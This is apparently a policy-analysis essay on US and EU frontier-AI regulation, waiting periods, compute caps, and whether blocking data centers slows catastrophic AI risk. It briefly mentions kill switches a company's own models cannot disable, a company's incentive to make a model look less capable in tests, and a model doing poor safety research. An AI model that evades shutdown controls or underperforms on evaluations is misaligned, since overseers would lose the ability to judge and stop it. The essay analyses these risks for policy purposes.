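Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act defines an incident too narrowly. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down a system. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch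 Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack met neither condition, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

Security rules protect a model's weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, which would undo nearly every other safeguard. The EU requires developers to protect frontier models and their physical infrastructure, and SB 53 requires developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

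Besides isolating its most sensitive models, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were and how many remain. Securing model weights does not address the risks from models that developers release openly.

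### The power to block a model

All three serious bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but they differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require approval before release, so a company that can't satisfy the regulator would have to wait. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a company could release a model unless the commerce secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

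The difference between a licensing rule and an imminent-risk rule could decide most of the hard cases. Suppose tests suggest that a model might help someone make a pathogen, but nobody can tell whether a novice could complete the process. A licensing rule would keep the model off the market, while an imminent-risk rule would probably allow its sale. Licensing would also hold back more harmless models, so it suits risks of irreversible harm better than risks that officials can contain by withdrawing the model in time.

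Blocking a release does not address the danger from models that stay inside the company. Amodei would let the government stop internal use and training as well, which Parekh called close to a license to train. The SAFE AI draft also covers internal use. It would require models to meet government safety standards and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately.

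In the EU, the Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but a recall can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would go furthest. It would cover AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, as well as AI that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the government. The comparison with human abilities is hard to apply because models already surpass most people at mathematics and hacking but still fail at some ordinary office work. A court could decide that the ban covers today's models, or that it won't cover any model for years. A list of forbidden abilities would be easier to enforce, although testers might discover that a model has one of those abilities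 only after a company has built it.

### Waiting periods and pacing

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal. The wait gives people time to study the model before it is used to build another.

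The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose it makes the work s times as fast as the old model did, and the developer has to wait w days before using it. The successor then arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/s)

days, provided the work would have taken longer than w days with the old model. If the new model makes research 25% faster, s is 1.25, and a 14-day wait delays the successor by about three days. A 90-day wait delays it by 18. If research becomes five times as fast, the same waits cause delays of 11 and 72 days.

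A waiting period thus slows ordinary progress only a little but slows runaway progress a lot. Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a model could build its successor almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 new generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic's own 14-day version is therefore useful mainly as a trial, and restraining recursive self-improvement would require the longer wait.

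The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Someone also has to decide what that phrase means. The exemption for safety research could become another loophole, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often also makes it more useful.

Waiting periods slow one company's research loop, whereas pacing limits progress across the industry. In September Amodei suggested that a government could either limit the compute that companies use for capability research or block models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. By November Amodei preferred blocking models because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Parekh noted that this option also avoids directly reducing demand for chips. But a regulator can count chips more easily than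 it can measure abilities, and a company has a reason to make its model look less capable in tests.

The SAFE AI draft would let the federal testing center require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or the resources they put into developing them, and to keep people meaningfully involved. California may act sooner. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a plan from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration would let the state cap the compute a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. The plan also includes emergency shutdown orders and kill switches that a company's own models can't disable. None of it is law, but the legislature returns on December 7 and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

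Timing is a serious problem for any such rule. Wiblin cited evidence that full recursive self-improvement might begin to be possible by the summer of 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its provisions would start 18 months later, in September 2028. Developers can release new models much faster than that. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks this autumn.

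In November, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on how capable AI could be relative to people. Companies would raise these limits as safeguards improved. According to Parekh, the proposal had no enforcement, waiting period or role for government. It therefore has the weakness Schiff saw in voluntary promises generally.

### Objections

Some critics think the largest companies want regulation because it will keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video startup, argued that only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply with rules for frontier developers, and that these same companies will write the rules. Bogen and coauthors also warn of "regulatory moats". The thresholds weaken this objection because most startups are far too small to reach them. But a threshold could still discourage an ambitious newcomer that is about to cross it.

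Capture could also make the rules too lenient. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that it would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably a step backward from existing law. Amodei's November principles are considerably more demanding than the draft. The October draft is a reason for legislators to get their technical advice from people who don't work for the companies.

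Regulators might also measure the wrong things. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If a test misses a dangerous ability, a government certificate could make customers less careful. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports FRONTIER, proposed a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes (Capitol Releases). Competition could produce better tests for common failures. With catastrophic failures, officials may have no outcomes to judge verifiers by until one happens, so they would do better to plant known flaws in a model and see which verifiers find them.

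Le Pogam's sharpest criticism was that Amodei, who discussed aligning AI at length, didn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. A president could use that power to punish a company for its politics. Amodei did ask for a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but a process can be slow when a model is already causing harm. One compromise is to let officials stop a model at once and require them to justify the order in court within days. That protects a company from a long unjustified ban, though a few days offline could still cost it a great deal.

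Supporters of the build-out worry most about China. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, and repeated delays would add up. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls and better security. The case for better security is persuasive even without the other measures, because the theft of one frontier model could shorten the US lead by far more than six weeks.

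Others think these proposals are too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", while Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A 90-day wait before a superintelligent model builds another will do little to reassure someone who thinks nobody knows how to control such a model. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why. They disagree about the evidence on control, and better inspection won't settle that unless the inspectors can stop a model that fails.

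Amodei conceded the argument against relying on promises, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk. That argument applies to both the White House Accord and Anthropic's own measures. But binding federal rules may be delayed. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed.

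### What compliance costs

Published figures on compliance costs are scarce. Anthropic's filter for information about biological weapons adds about 5% to the cost of running its models, according to the investor service Longport. If Anthropic passed on the full cost, the burden on diffusion would be small. For example, a firm that pays $20 for AI work that saves it $100 would pay $21 instead, and its net saving would fall from $80 to $79.

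Testing can be cheap too. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total, probably far less than the staff time AISI needed to build the network cost. Six embedded evaluators at $500,000 each would cost a company $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. Customers also bear some costs. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts for new safety and reporting duties if they use frontier models.

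Delay could cost much more. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, a two-month delay would cost its developer $1 billion in sales, over 300 times as much as the evaluators. A waiting period of the kind Amodei proposed avoids most of this loss, because customers can use the new model while the developer's researchers cannot. Anthropic's current pause on general releases, which the company will keep until it gets better at detecting misuse, does delay customers' access.

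Even a long delay would cost the economy as a whole little if the ordinary productivity forecasts are right. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At that rate, delaying all of AI's gains by two months would leave output about 0.11% lower than otherwise, or roughly $34 billion a year in the United States. Holding back only new models would cost less, because firms would go on adopting the ones they have.

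At $10 million a life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one in 100,000. If AI were adding 10 percentage points to annual growth, as in Amodei's most optimistic forecast, the reduction would need to be about one in 7,000. Nobody has measured how much two months of extra testing reduces the risk. Reductions of this size are plausible to anyone who takes the surveys of AI researchers seriously, but less plausible to someone who considers the danger remote or expects another country to release an equivalent model in the meantime.

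### Defenses outside the AI companies

The resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan favor act on the last link in the chain and don't require regulating developers. If nine in ten water companies have fixed a flaw, an attacker can use it to disable only the rest. Developers can help by giving defenders early access to a new model, as the June 2026 executive order encouraged.

Finding software flaws early is only useful if someone fixes them. The software company has to write and test a patch, and every customer has to install it. Publishing the patch can put customers who are slow to install it at greater risk, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison faster. Hospitals and small utilities therefore need staff, spare equipment and automatic updates, and a government that funds only the search for flaws may leave them more exposed.

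Organizations can also limit the AI agents they use. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find agents on a network, verify who built them and monitor what they do. This would help against misuse and accidents, although an agent that enters the network from outside would not register itself.

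Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most practical defense against biological weapons. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from manufacturers. A manufacturer that screens compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins and, if it finds a match, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want that DNA.

Customers can evade screening by splitting a DNA order among several companies, using a company that doesn't screen, or buying a machine to make DNA in their own laboratory. AI adds another way. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that they might keep their function but look unfamiliar to screening software, and the software missed many of them. After the researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch, about 3% of the designs most likely to work still escaped detection.

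*America's AI Action Plan* proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, and that DNA companies share information about suspicious customers. Sharing would make it easier to catch orders split between companies. But a rule tied to federal research money doesn't cover private buyers, who include the people most likely to misuse the material. Requiring every DNA company and every maker of laboratory synthesis machines to screen would cover more of these buyers.

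## Whether building or blocking data centers changes the risk

Safety rules apply to models and their developers. Opponents of data centers would intervene earlier, by blocking the buildings and power supply that new models depend on. A data center adds to catastrophic risk mainly if its compute lets developers build dangerous models before safeguards and defenses are ready. How much risk it adds depends on how much of the compute goes into frontier research and how much time that saves.

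### From electricity to operations

A data center's power supply limits how many chips it can run. The best public figures come from OpenAI, which has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster over the same period, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a gigawatt ran the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and about 900,000 in 2025.

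An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that chips reach between 15% and 35% of their top speed in the main stage of training. At 25%, a gigawatt's worth of chips performs about

900,000 × 10^15 × 0.25 = 2.25 × 10^20

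operations a second. It would pass California's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, in about five days.

### How developers divide their compute

Developers use compute for research and for serving users, and most of the research compute goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 10% of it on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The final-run share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample. These are also shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation.

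| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66%, including internal use | At most 34%, including free users |

The OpenAI row comes from Epoch AI's explorer. The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which relies on press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as analyzed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they accounted for only about 5% of its compute spending that year.

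Serving users is only part of inference. When Anthropic's employees have AI agents write code or run experiments, that inference counts as research. Some training also consists largely of inference, because the model attempts a task many times and the software adjusts the model based on the results.

Anthropic told investors that it did not have enough compute to meet customer demand. The share of its compute that it spent on paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Part of the drop came from cheaper service, since revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Still, Anthropic put most of its compute into research while customers wanted more. If blocked data centers made compute scarcer, the shortage might affect customers before researchers.

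### Why one site can do several jobs

Anthropic's 2025 paper on building AI in America treated training and inference as separate construction problems. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. Inference can run in smaller data centers near users, which gives them faster answers. On this account, a government could approve the small sites for their economic benefits and worry only about the risk from the giant ones.

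In practice, the same chips do both training and inference. At Amazon's Project Rainier, a group of data centers in three states that runs Anthropic's models, some chips switched between the two without any rebuilding or new permits. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most of the chips handled inference, but that Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using Claude.

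A site that never trains a frontier model can still help to produce one. Suppose a developer uses a large data center half the time to serve users and half the time for research. If the developer moves those users to several new small sites that only run inference, it can use the large site entirely for research, which doubles the compute available there for experiments and training.

The company that uses a data center can also change, so officials who approve a site because they trust its first user can't count on that user staying. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, campaigned against pollution from a data center belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2026, xAI rented all of Colossus 1, one of its two Memphis data centers, and part of the second to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

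### The 2025 projection and what followed

Anthropic projected at least 50 gigawatts for US AI by 2028, of which 20 to 25 would go to frontier training. It expected a single training run to need a 5-gigawatt data center by then, and got the training figure by multiplying that by a handful of competing companies.

Anthropic's projected national total now looks plausible and possibly low. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, as Epoch AI reported in May. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts in 2027, it alone would be using about a quarter of that total a year before the projection's date, though some of its capacity may be abroad. Both companies depend heavily on investors, so these forecasts could prove too high if AI financing falls.

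Anthropic's target of a 5-gigawatt training site is harder to reach. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to computing capacity, Hyperion would need about 4 gigawatts, and probably less with newer chips.

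The division between training and inference is the least useful part of the projection. It has no separate category for experiments, which use most research compute. The 20 to 25 gigawatts are best understood as the power developers would need during their largest training runs. For the rest of the year, they could use the same sites to run experiments or serve customers.

### How much time a data center saves

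Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute behind frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a developer with k times as much compute as it would otherwise have had reaches any given size of training run earlier by

ln k / ln 5

years. With 10% more compute, k is 1.1 and the developer gets there about 22 days sooner. With half as much, it gets there about 5.2 months later.

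The same formula gives a rough value for a single data center. Suppose a developer has 5.5 gigawatts, about what forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have at the end of 2026.

| Change in the developer's compute | Effect on the date of a given training run |
|---|---|
| One more 100-megawatt data center | 4 days earlier |
| 10% more compute | 22 days earlier |
| One more 1-gigawatt data center | 38 days earlier |
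| Half as much compute | 5.2 months later |

A town that blocks a 100-megawatt data center delays one developer by at most four days, and by less if the developer finds another site. If hundreds of towns did this, the combined effect could be real, but most data centers do not serve frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, models for images and biology, and software that recommends posts and advertisements.

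These results depend on how fast compute is growing. They hardly change if it grows 4.5 times a year. At that rate, 10% more compute brings progress forward by 23 days, and half as much delays it by five and a half months. At 2.5 times a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing capacity are growing, the gain is 38 days and the delay is nine months. Epoch AI expects the largest developers' compute growth to slow within a few years, unless growth across the industry speeds up, because they will run out of other users' compute to take over. Each data center would then affect the timing more than it does now.

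The formula also assumes that a developer's training runs grow in proportion to its total compute. Epoch AI found that longer runs accounted for about a third of past growth in training compute, and a longer run needs no new construction. Runs may stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because beyond that point waiting for better chips and methods should usually improve results more than training for longer.

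The factors the formula leaves out matter more. Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a delay in compute need not delay capability by as much. But researchers find those methods partly through experiments, which need compute. Automated research makes the search depend even more on compute, since running more AI agents is like hiring more researchers. A compute shortage would therefore slow both training runs and the search for better methods, unless it pushed researchers toward less compute-intensive ideas they would otherwise have neglected.

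OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so they could also sign their next contracts for data centers abroad if they couldn't find enough compute in the United States. Frontier models would then arrive somewhat later, and American officials would have less control over the data centers.

Delaying one part of AI development can have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic recently decided to delay training its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is holding back one large training run, while most of the work toward later models continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The group also expects that if Anthropic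 kept up its 14-day waiting period while AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

### Whether holding back compute stores up a jump

Some critics of pauses think limiting compute could make AI more dangerous later. Suppose a government limits the size of training runs for two years, while companies keep buying chips and building data centers for their customers. If the compute available for a large run keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could train a model with 25 times as much compute once the limit ends. Without the limit, they would have trained several intermediate models, and safety researchers could have studied each one. Researchers call this stored-up capacity a compute overhang.

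A limit on the size of single training runs also gives developers a reason to look for ways around it, such as splitting a large job into pieces below the limit or finding methods that need less compute. Those discoveries would remain useful after the limit ended, making the jump at that point larger.

Supporters of a pause can reply that, even with the jump, the largest model in the example arrives no earlier than it would have without the limit, unless the search for loopholes produced discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made. Safety researchers and defenders have also had two extra years. The government could also raise the limit in steps. If it let the maximum size triple every six months, developers would need about a year and a half to close a 25-fold gap, and researchers could study a new model at each step.

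How useful those two years are depends on whether lessons from existing models carry over to larger ones. In one discouraging case, GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research, but OpenAI found almost no sign of the problem in the previous model, so more time with that model might not have revealed it. Other safety work, such as replacing insecure software or isolating test environments, would help with any model.

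The overhang argument is much stronger against limits on training than against limits on construction. If nobody builds new data centers, less compute accumulates. After a construction ban ended, compute would grow gradually, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Companies could prepare land, permits and chip orders during the ban, which would shorten the wait but probably not eliminate it.

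Some proposals would pause frontier research and keep using existing AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that even if frontier development stopped, existing models could support years of economic growth, given more data centers. Growth would then require more computing power for customers, while safety would require that none of it be used to train larger models. This approach would also build up the most computing power that could quickly be diverted to training. Anthropic needed only an evening to switch chips at Project Rainier from serving customers to training.

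Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose an international agreement that would deal with part of this problem. It would limit the scale of training but let people keep using current AI applications. It would also restrict dangerous research, which would slow the discovery of better methods during the pause. Inspectors would need to be able to tell what chips were being used for, because they couldn't detect violations by counting data centers.

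### The moratorium bill

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would bar new AI data centers until "strong national safeguards are in place", according to Lightman's *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s at Congress*. The safeguards would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in its economic benefits, and that it doesn't raise utility prices or harm the environment.

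The bill had gained little support by May 2026. Representative Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, called a moratorium "suicidal for the country". Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said it would let competitors catch up and that some communities would welcome a data center for the tax revenue. Most of the competing bills Lightman describes deal with who pays for electricity, an issue Congress has since addressed in the permitting act.

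The moratorium's biggest weakness as a way to reduce catastrophic risk is that it could take effect too late. If it spared data centers already under construction, new sites would keep opening for about two years, and it would have little effect on frontier developers until 2029. Some researchers think AI could be building its own successors by the summer of 2027. A moratorium that also stopped work on half-finished sites would take effect much sooner, but their owners and lenders would lose billions of dollars and probably sue.

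Developers could also keep increasing their compute without new buildings. At the end of 2025 the five largest used nearly half of the world's AI compute, so taking over all the rest would roughly double their supply. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, and at that pace a doubling covers only about six months of growth. Replacing old chips would help more in the long run. OpenAI's compute per gigawatt has risen by about a third a year, but if that were the only source of growth, its compute would take nearly two and a half years to double.

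A strict and lasting worldwide moratorium would greatly slow frontier AI, while one with exemptions might do little for several years. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal covers updates as well as new construction. If "updates" includes replacing chips, the bill would close a large loophole, but it would not cover data centers abroad.

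The moratorium might do more as a bargaining tool. Companies that want to build would have a reason to accept safety rules they now oppose, since construction could not resume without them. But the threat works only if Congress might carry it out, and Congress has just passed an act that speeds up construction. The bill also sets so many conditions for lifting the moratorium that companies might reasonably doubt whether any concession would end it.

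### What voters approved in November

Local opponents have had much more success. Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large projects. Few of the other results were close. Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

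The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has an exaggerated headline. Bonatesta counted only five full bans and twelve partial ones. Other measures limited the size of data centers, delayed them or gave residents more say. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

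The most common type of ballot measure capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, that is enough to run the equivalent of about 23,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The caps rule out the giant sites that suit frontier training but allow small ones that serve local users. Voters were probably thinking about the electricity grid. Since a frontier developer needs only a few giant sites, it can look for towns without a cap.

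Owners of existing data centers may benefit. National Law Review expects data centers that already have approvals and power to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build, and notes that state law protects many projects approved before the vote. Frontier developers can afford to pay more for them. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If local limits cause a shortage, a university or a small company may lose its compute to a frontier developer.

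### Why people object

In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75% of the public opposed data centers in their own communities. That figure includes both people worried about their well water and people worried about human extinction. The ballot measures are better evidence of motives because they specify what to restrict. National Law Review identifies their themes as electricity demand, size, community input, tax incentives and the pace of approvals, none of which concerns what AI models can do.

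Organizers describe similar priorities. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Davis also called data centers an environmental justice issue, because companies often choose to build them in Black and other marginalized communities, where they pollute the air and use a lot of water. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists energy bills, local control and land use, but adds the economic impact of AI and the speed of its expansion.

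Fear of AI itself was a late addition to these complaints. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that in mid-August people were already very upset about data centers, while the Hugging Face attack was only beginning to get attention. The two concerns then merged into one movement, which surprised Sun because many on the left had seen AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley crowd as the companies. The timing suggests that opposition to data centers arose mostly without fear of catastrophe, although that fear may be strengthening it now.

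Amodei sees public hostility to data centers as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". In this view, people who fear for their jobs oppose data centers because they can't vote against the AI models themselves. Amodei thinks AI companies should cover any increase in electricity prices, and expects the anger to keep surfacing in places like zoning disputes until governments have convincing answers on jobs and income.

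Amodei heads a company that needs data centers, so this view is convenient for him. The water limits and megawatt caps suggest that many voters' stated complaints are their real ones. The permitting act offers a partial test. If electricity bills are the main complaint, opposition should weaken where households can see that data centers pay their own costs, but if Amodei is right, it won't weaken much.

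AI Now makes a broader case for a temporary national moratorium. It argues that local governments can't solve the problem alone, because one data center can raise bills across a utility's territory and a company that meets resistance can move to a neighboring area. After opposition in Memphis, a developer moved one project across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. A national pause would give states, towns and utility regulators time to write rules before companies build more.

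AI Now also objects to the purpose of the build-out, arguing that AI gives employers and landlords more power over workers and tenants. It also argues that federal subsidies amount to a bailout for AI companies. Its case has little to do with catastrophic risk and would be just as strong if frontier models stopped improving. More than 200 environmental groups have called for a national moratorium until regulations are in place, and several Indigenous groups want a three-year moratorium on tribal lands.

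### Which concerns a construction ban would answer

| Concern | What a construction ban would do | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, water use and air pollution | Prevent them at that site, perhaps by moving them elsewhere | Limits on pollution and water use |
| Higher electricity bills | Prevent future increases caused by new data centers | Making data centers pay their full costs |
| Job loss | Slow it by making AI scarcer and more expensive | Wage insurance, training and income support |
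| Concentrated corporate power | Reduce new building but make existing sites more valuable | Competition law |
| Catastrophe | Delay more capable models by an uncertain amount | Limits on dangerous training and research |

A ban works best against local harms. A town that doesn't want a noisy industrial site can refuse it without needing a theory about AI to justify the decision. The country loses little if the company builds somewhere more suitable, although the site may end up in a poorer town with less power to refuse.

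Blocking data centers could affect workers more than it first appears. Companies that replace staff with AI need inference every day, and a developer short of compute is likely to cut inference for customers first. Higher inference prices would make some automation unprofitable and give workers more time to adjust. They would also slow the spread of AI that makes people more productive without replacing them. Electricians would lose work building the data centers.

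The same preference for research makes a ban less effective at preventing catastrophe. At Anthropic, up to 34% of compute spending went to serving paying and free users in the first half of 2026. If the company lost a third of its compute, it could keep its research at full strength by cutting off nearly all of those users. It wouldn't go that far, because it would lose its revenue, but even if it cut off fewer users, the ban would hurt the economy more than it slowed frontier research.

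Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap that halved Anthropic's research compute would free about a third of its total compute for customers, who already want more than they can get. Customers would benefit and frontier development would slow, at least while the cap lasted. Lifland doesn't expect any US measure to be enough on its own, because making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China.

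## Permit conditions, chip exports and federal preemption

A construction ban or a cap on research compute gives up some growth to gain time. Governments have also tried to trade some growth for some safety, or the reverse. They have offered federal land and quick permits in return for security, allowed chip sales to China in return for revenue and market share, and proposed to replace state AI laws with federal ones. Such a trade is worth making only if each side wants what the other offers and can't easily break its promise.

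### Faster permits in return for security

Six days before leaving office in January 2025, President Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three federal sites each, if possible, and lease them to AI companies for frontier data centers. Under the order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), agencies would try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025 so that the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

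In return, tenants would have to follow security standards covering model weights and disclose their funders to the government. They would also sign a memorandum letting the US AI Safety Institute evaluate the models they developed, ran or stored on the site. The Defense Department would write rules for protecting the chips, with penalties for violations.

The testing condition was weaker than the security conditions because the order didn't say what would happen if a model turned out to be dangerous, and a tenant could train its riskiest model somewhere else. Tenants also had to meet conditions unrelated to catastrophic risk. They had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and make plans to rent spare computing power to small companies.

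The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued soon afterward that the order offered companies too little. Building on federal land triggers an environmental review that a private site may avoid, and the order had no comprehensive plan to speed up permitting. IFP also thought the clean-power rule would put American sites at a disadvantage because gas turbines were the realistic short-term option.

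IFP proposed "special compute zones" for data center clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return companies would protect their models well enough to stop hackers working for a foreign state. IFP linked the two because a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals, and faster access to power would compensate it.

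The security conditions included the top level of the Defense Department's contractor certification and strict limits on which data each employee could reach. IFP acknowledged that existing standards would not stop the best attackers, and wanted intelligence agencies to test the defenses and screen staff. But its conditions dealt with theft and sabotage, so a company could meet all of them and still release a model that helps people make pathogens.

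People living near the zones might also lose some of their say. IFP suggested using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to speed up or waive environmental reviews and possibly override local zoning.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025 and dropped its conditions. The replacement, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land, quicker reviews, and loans, grants or tax incentives to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, among other projects. It includes general language about national security but no requirement to protect model weights or submit models for testing.

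| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Special compute zones, early 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies get | Federal land, priority for permits | Faster permits, financing, priority for equipment | Federal land, faster permits, financing |
| Security for model weights | Required | Required, at a higher standard | Not required |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Agreement to cooperate with federal testers | Not among the conditions | Not required |
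| Power | New clean power | Any source, including gas | Mainly sources that can run at any hour |
| Result | Revoked after six months | Never adopted as a whole | In force |

Data center projects on federal sites have moved slowly even without safety conditions. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. According to the agency's announcement (NNSA 2026), the project will have its own power plants and won't shift costs to other electricity customers. The announcement doesn't mention testing AI models, but the lease wasn't final and the agency could still add terms.

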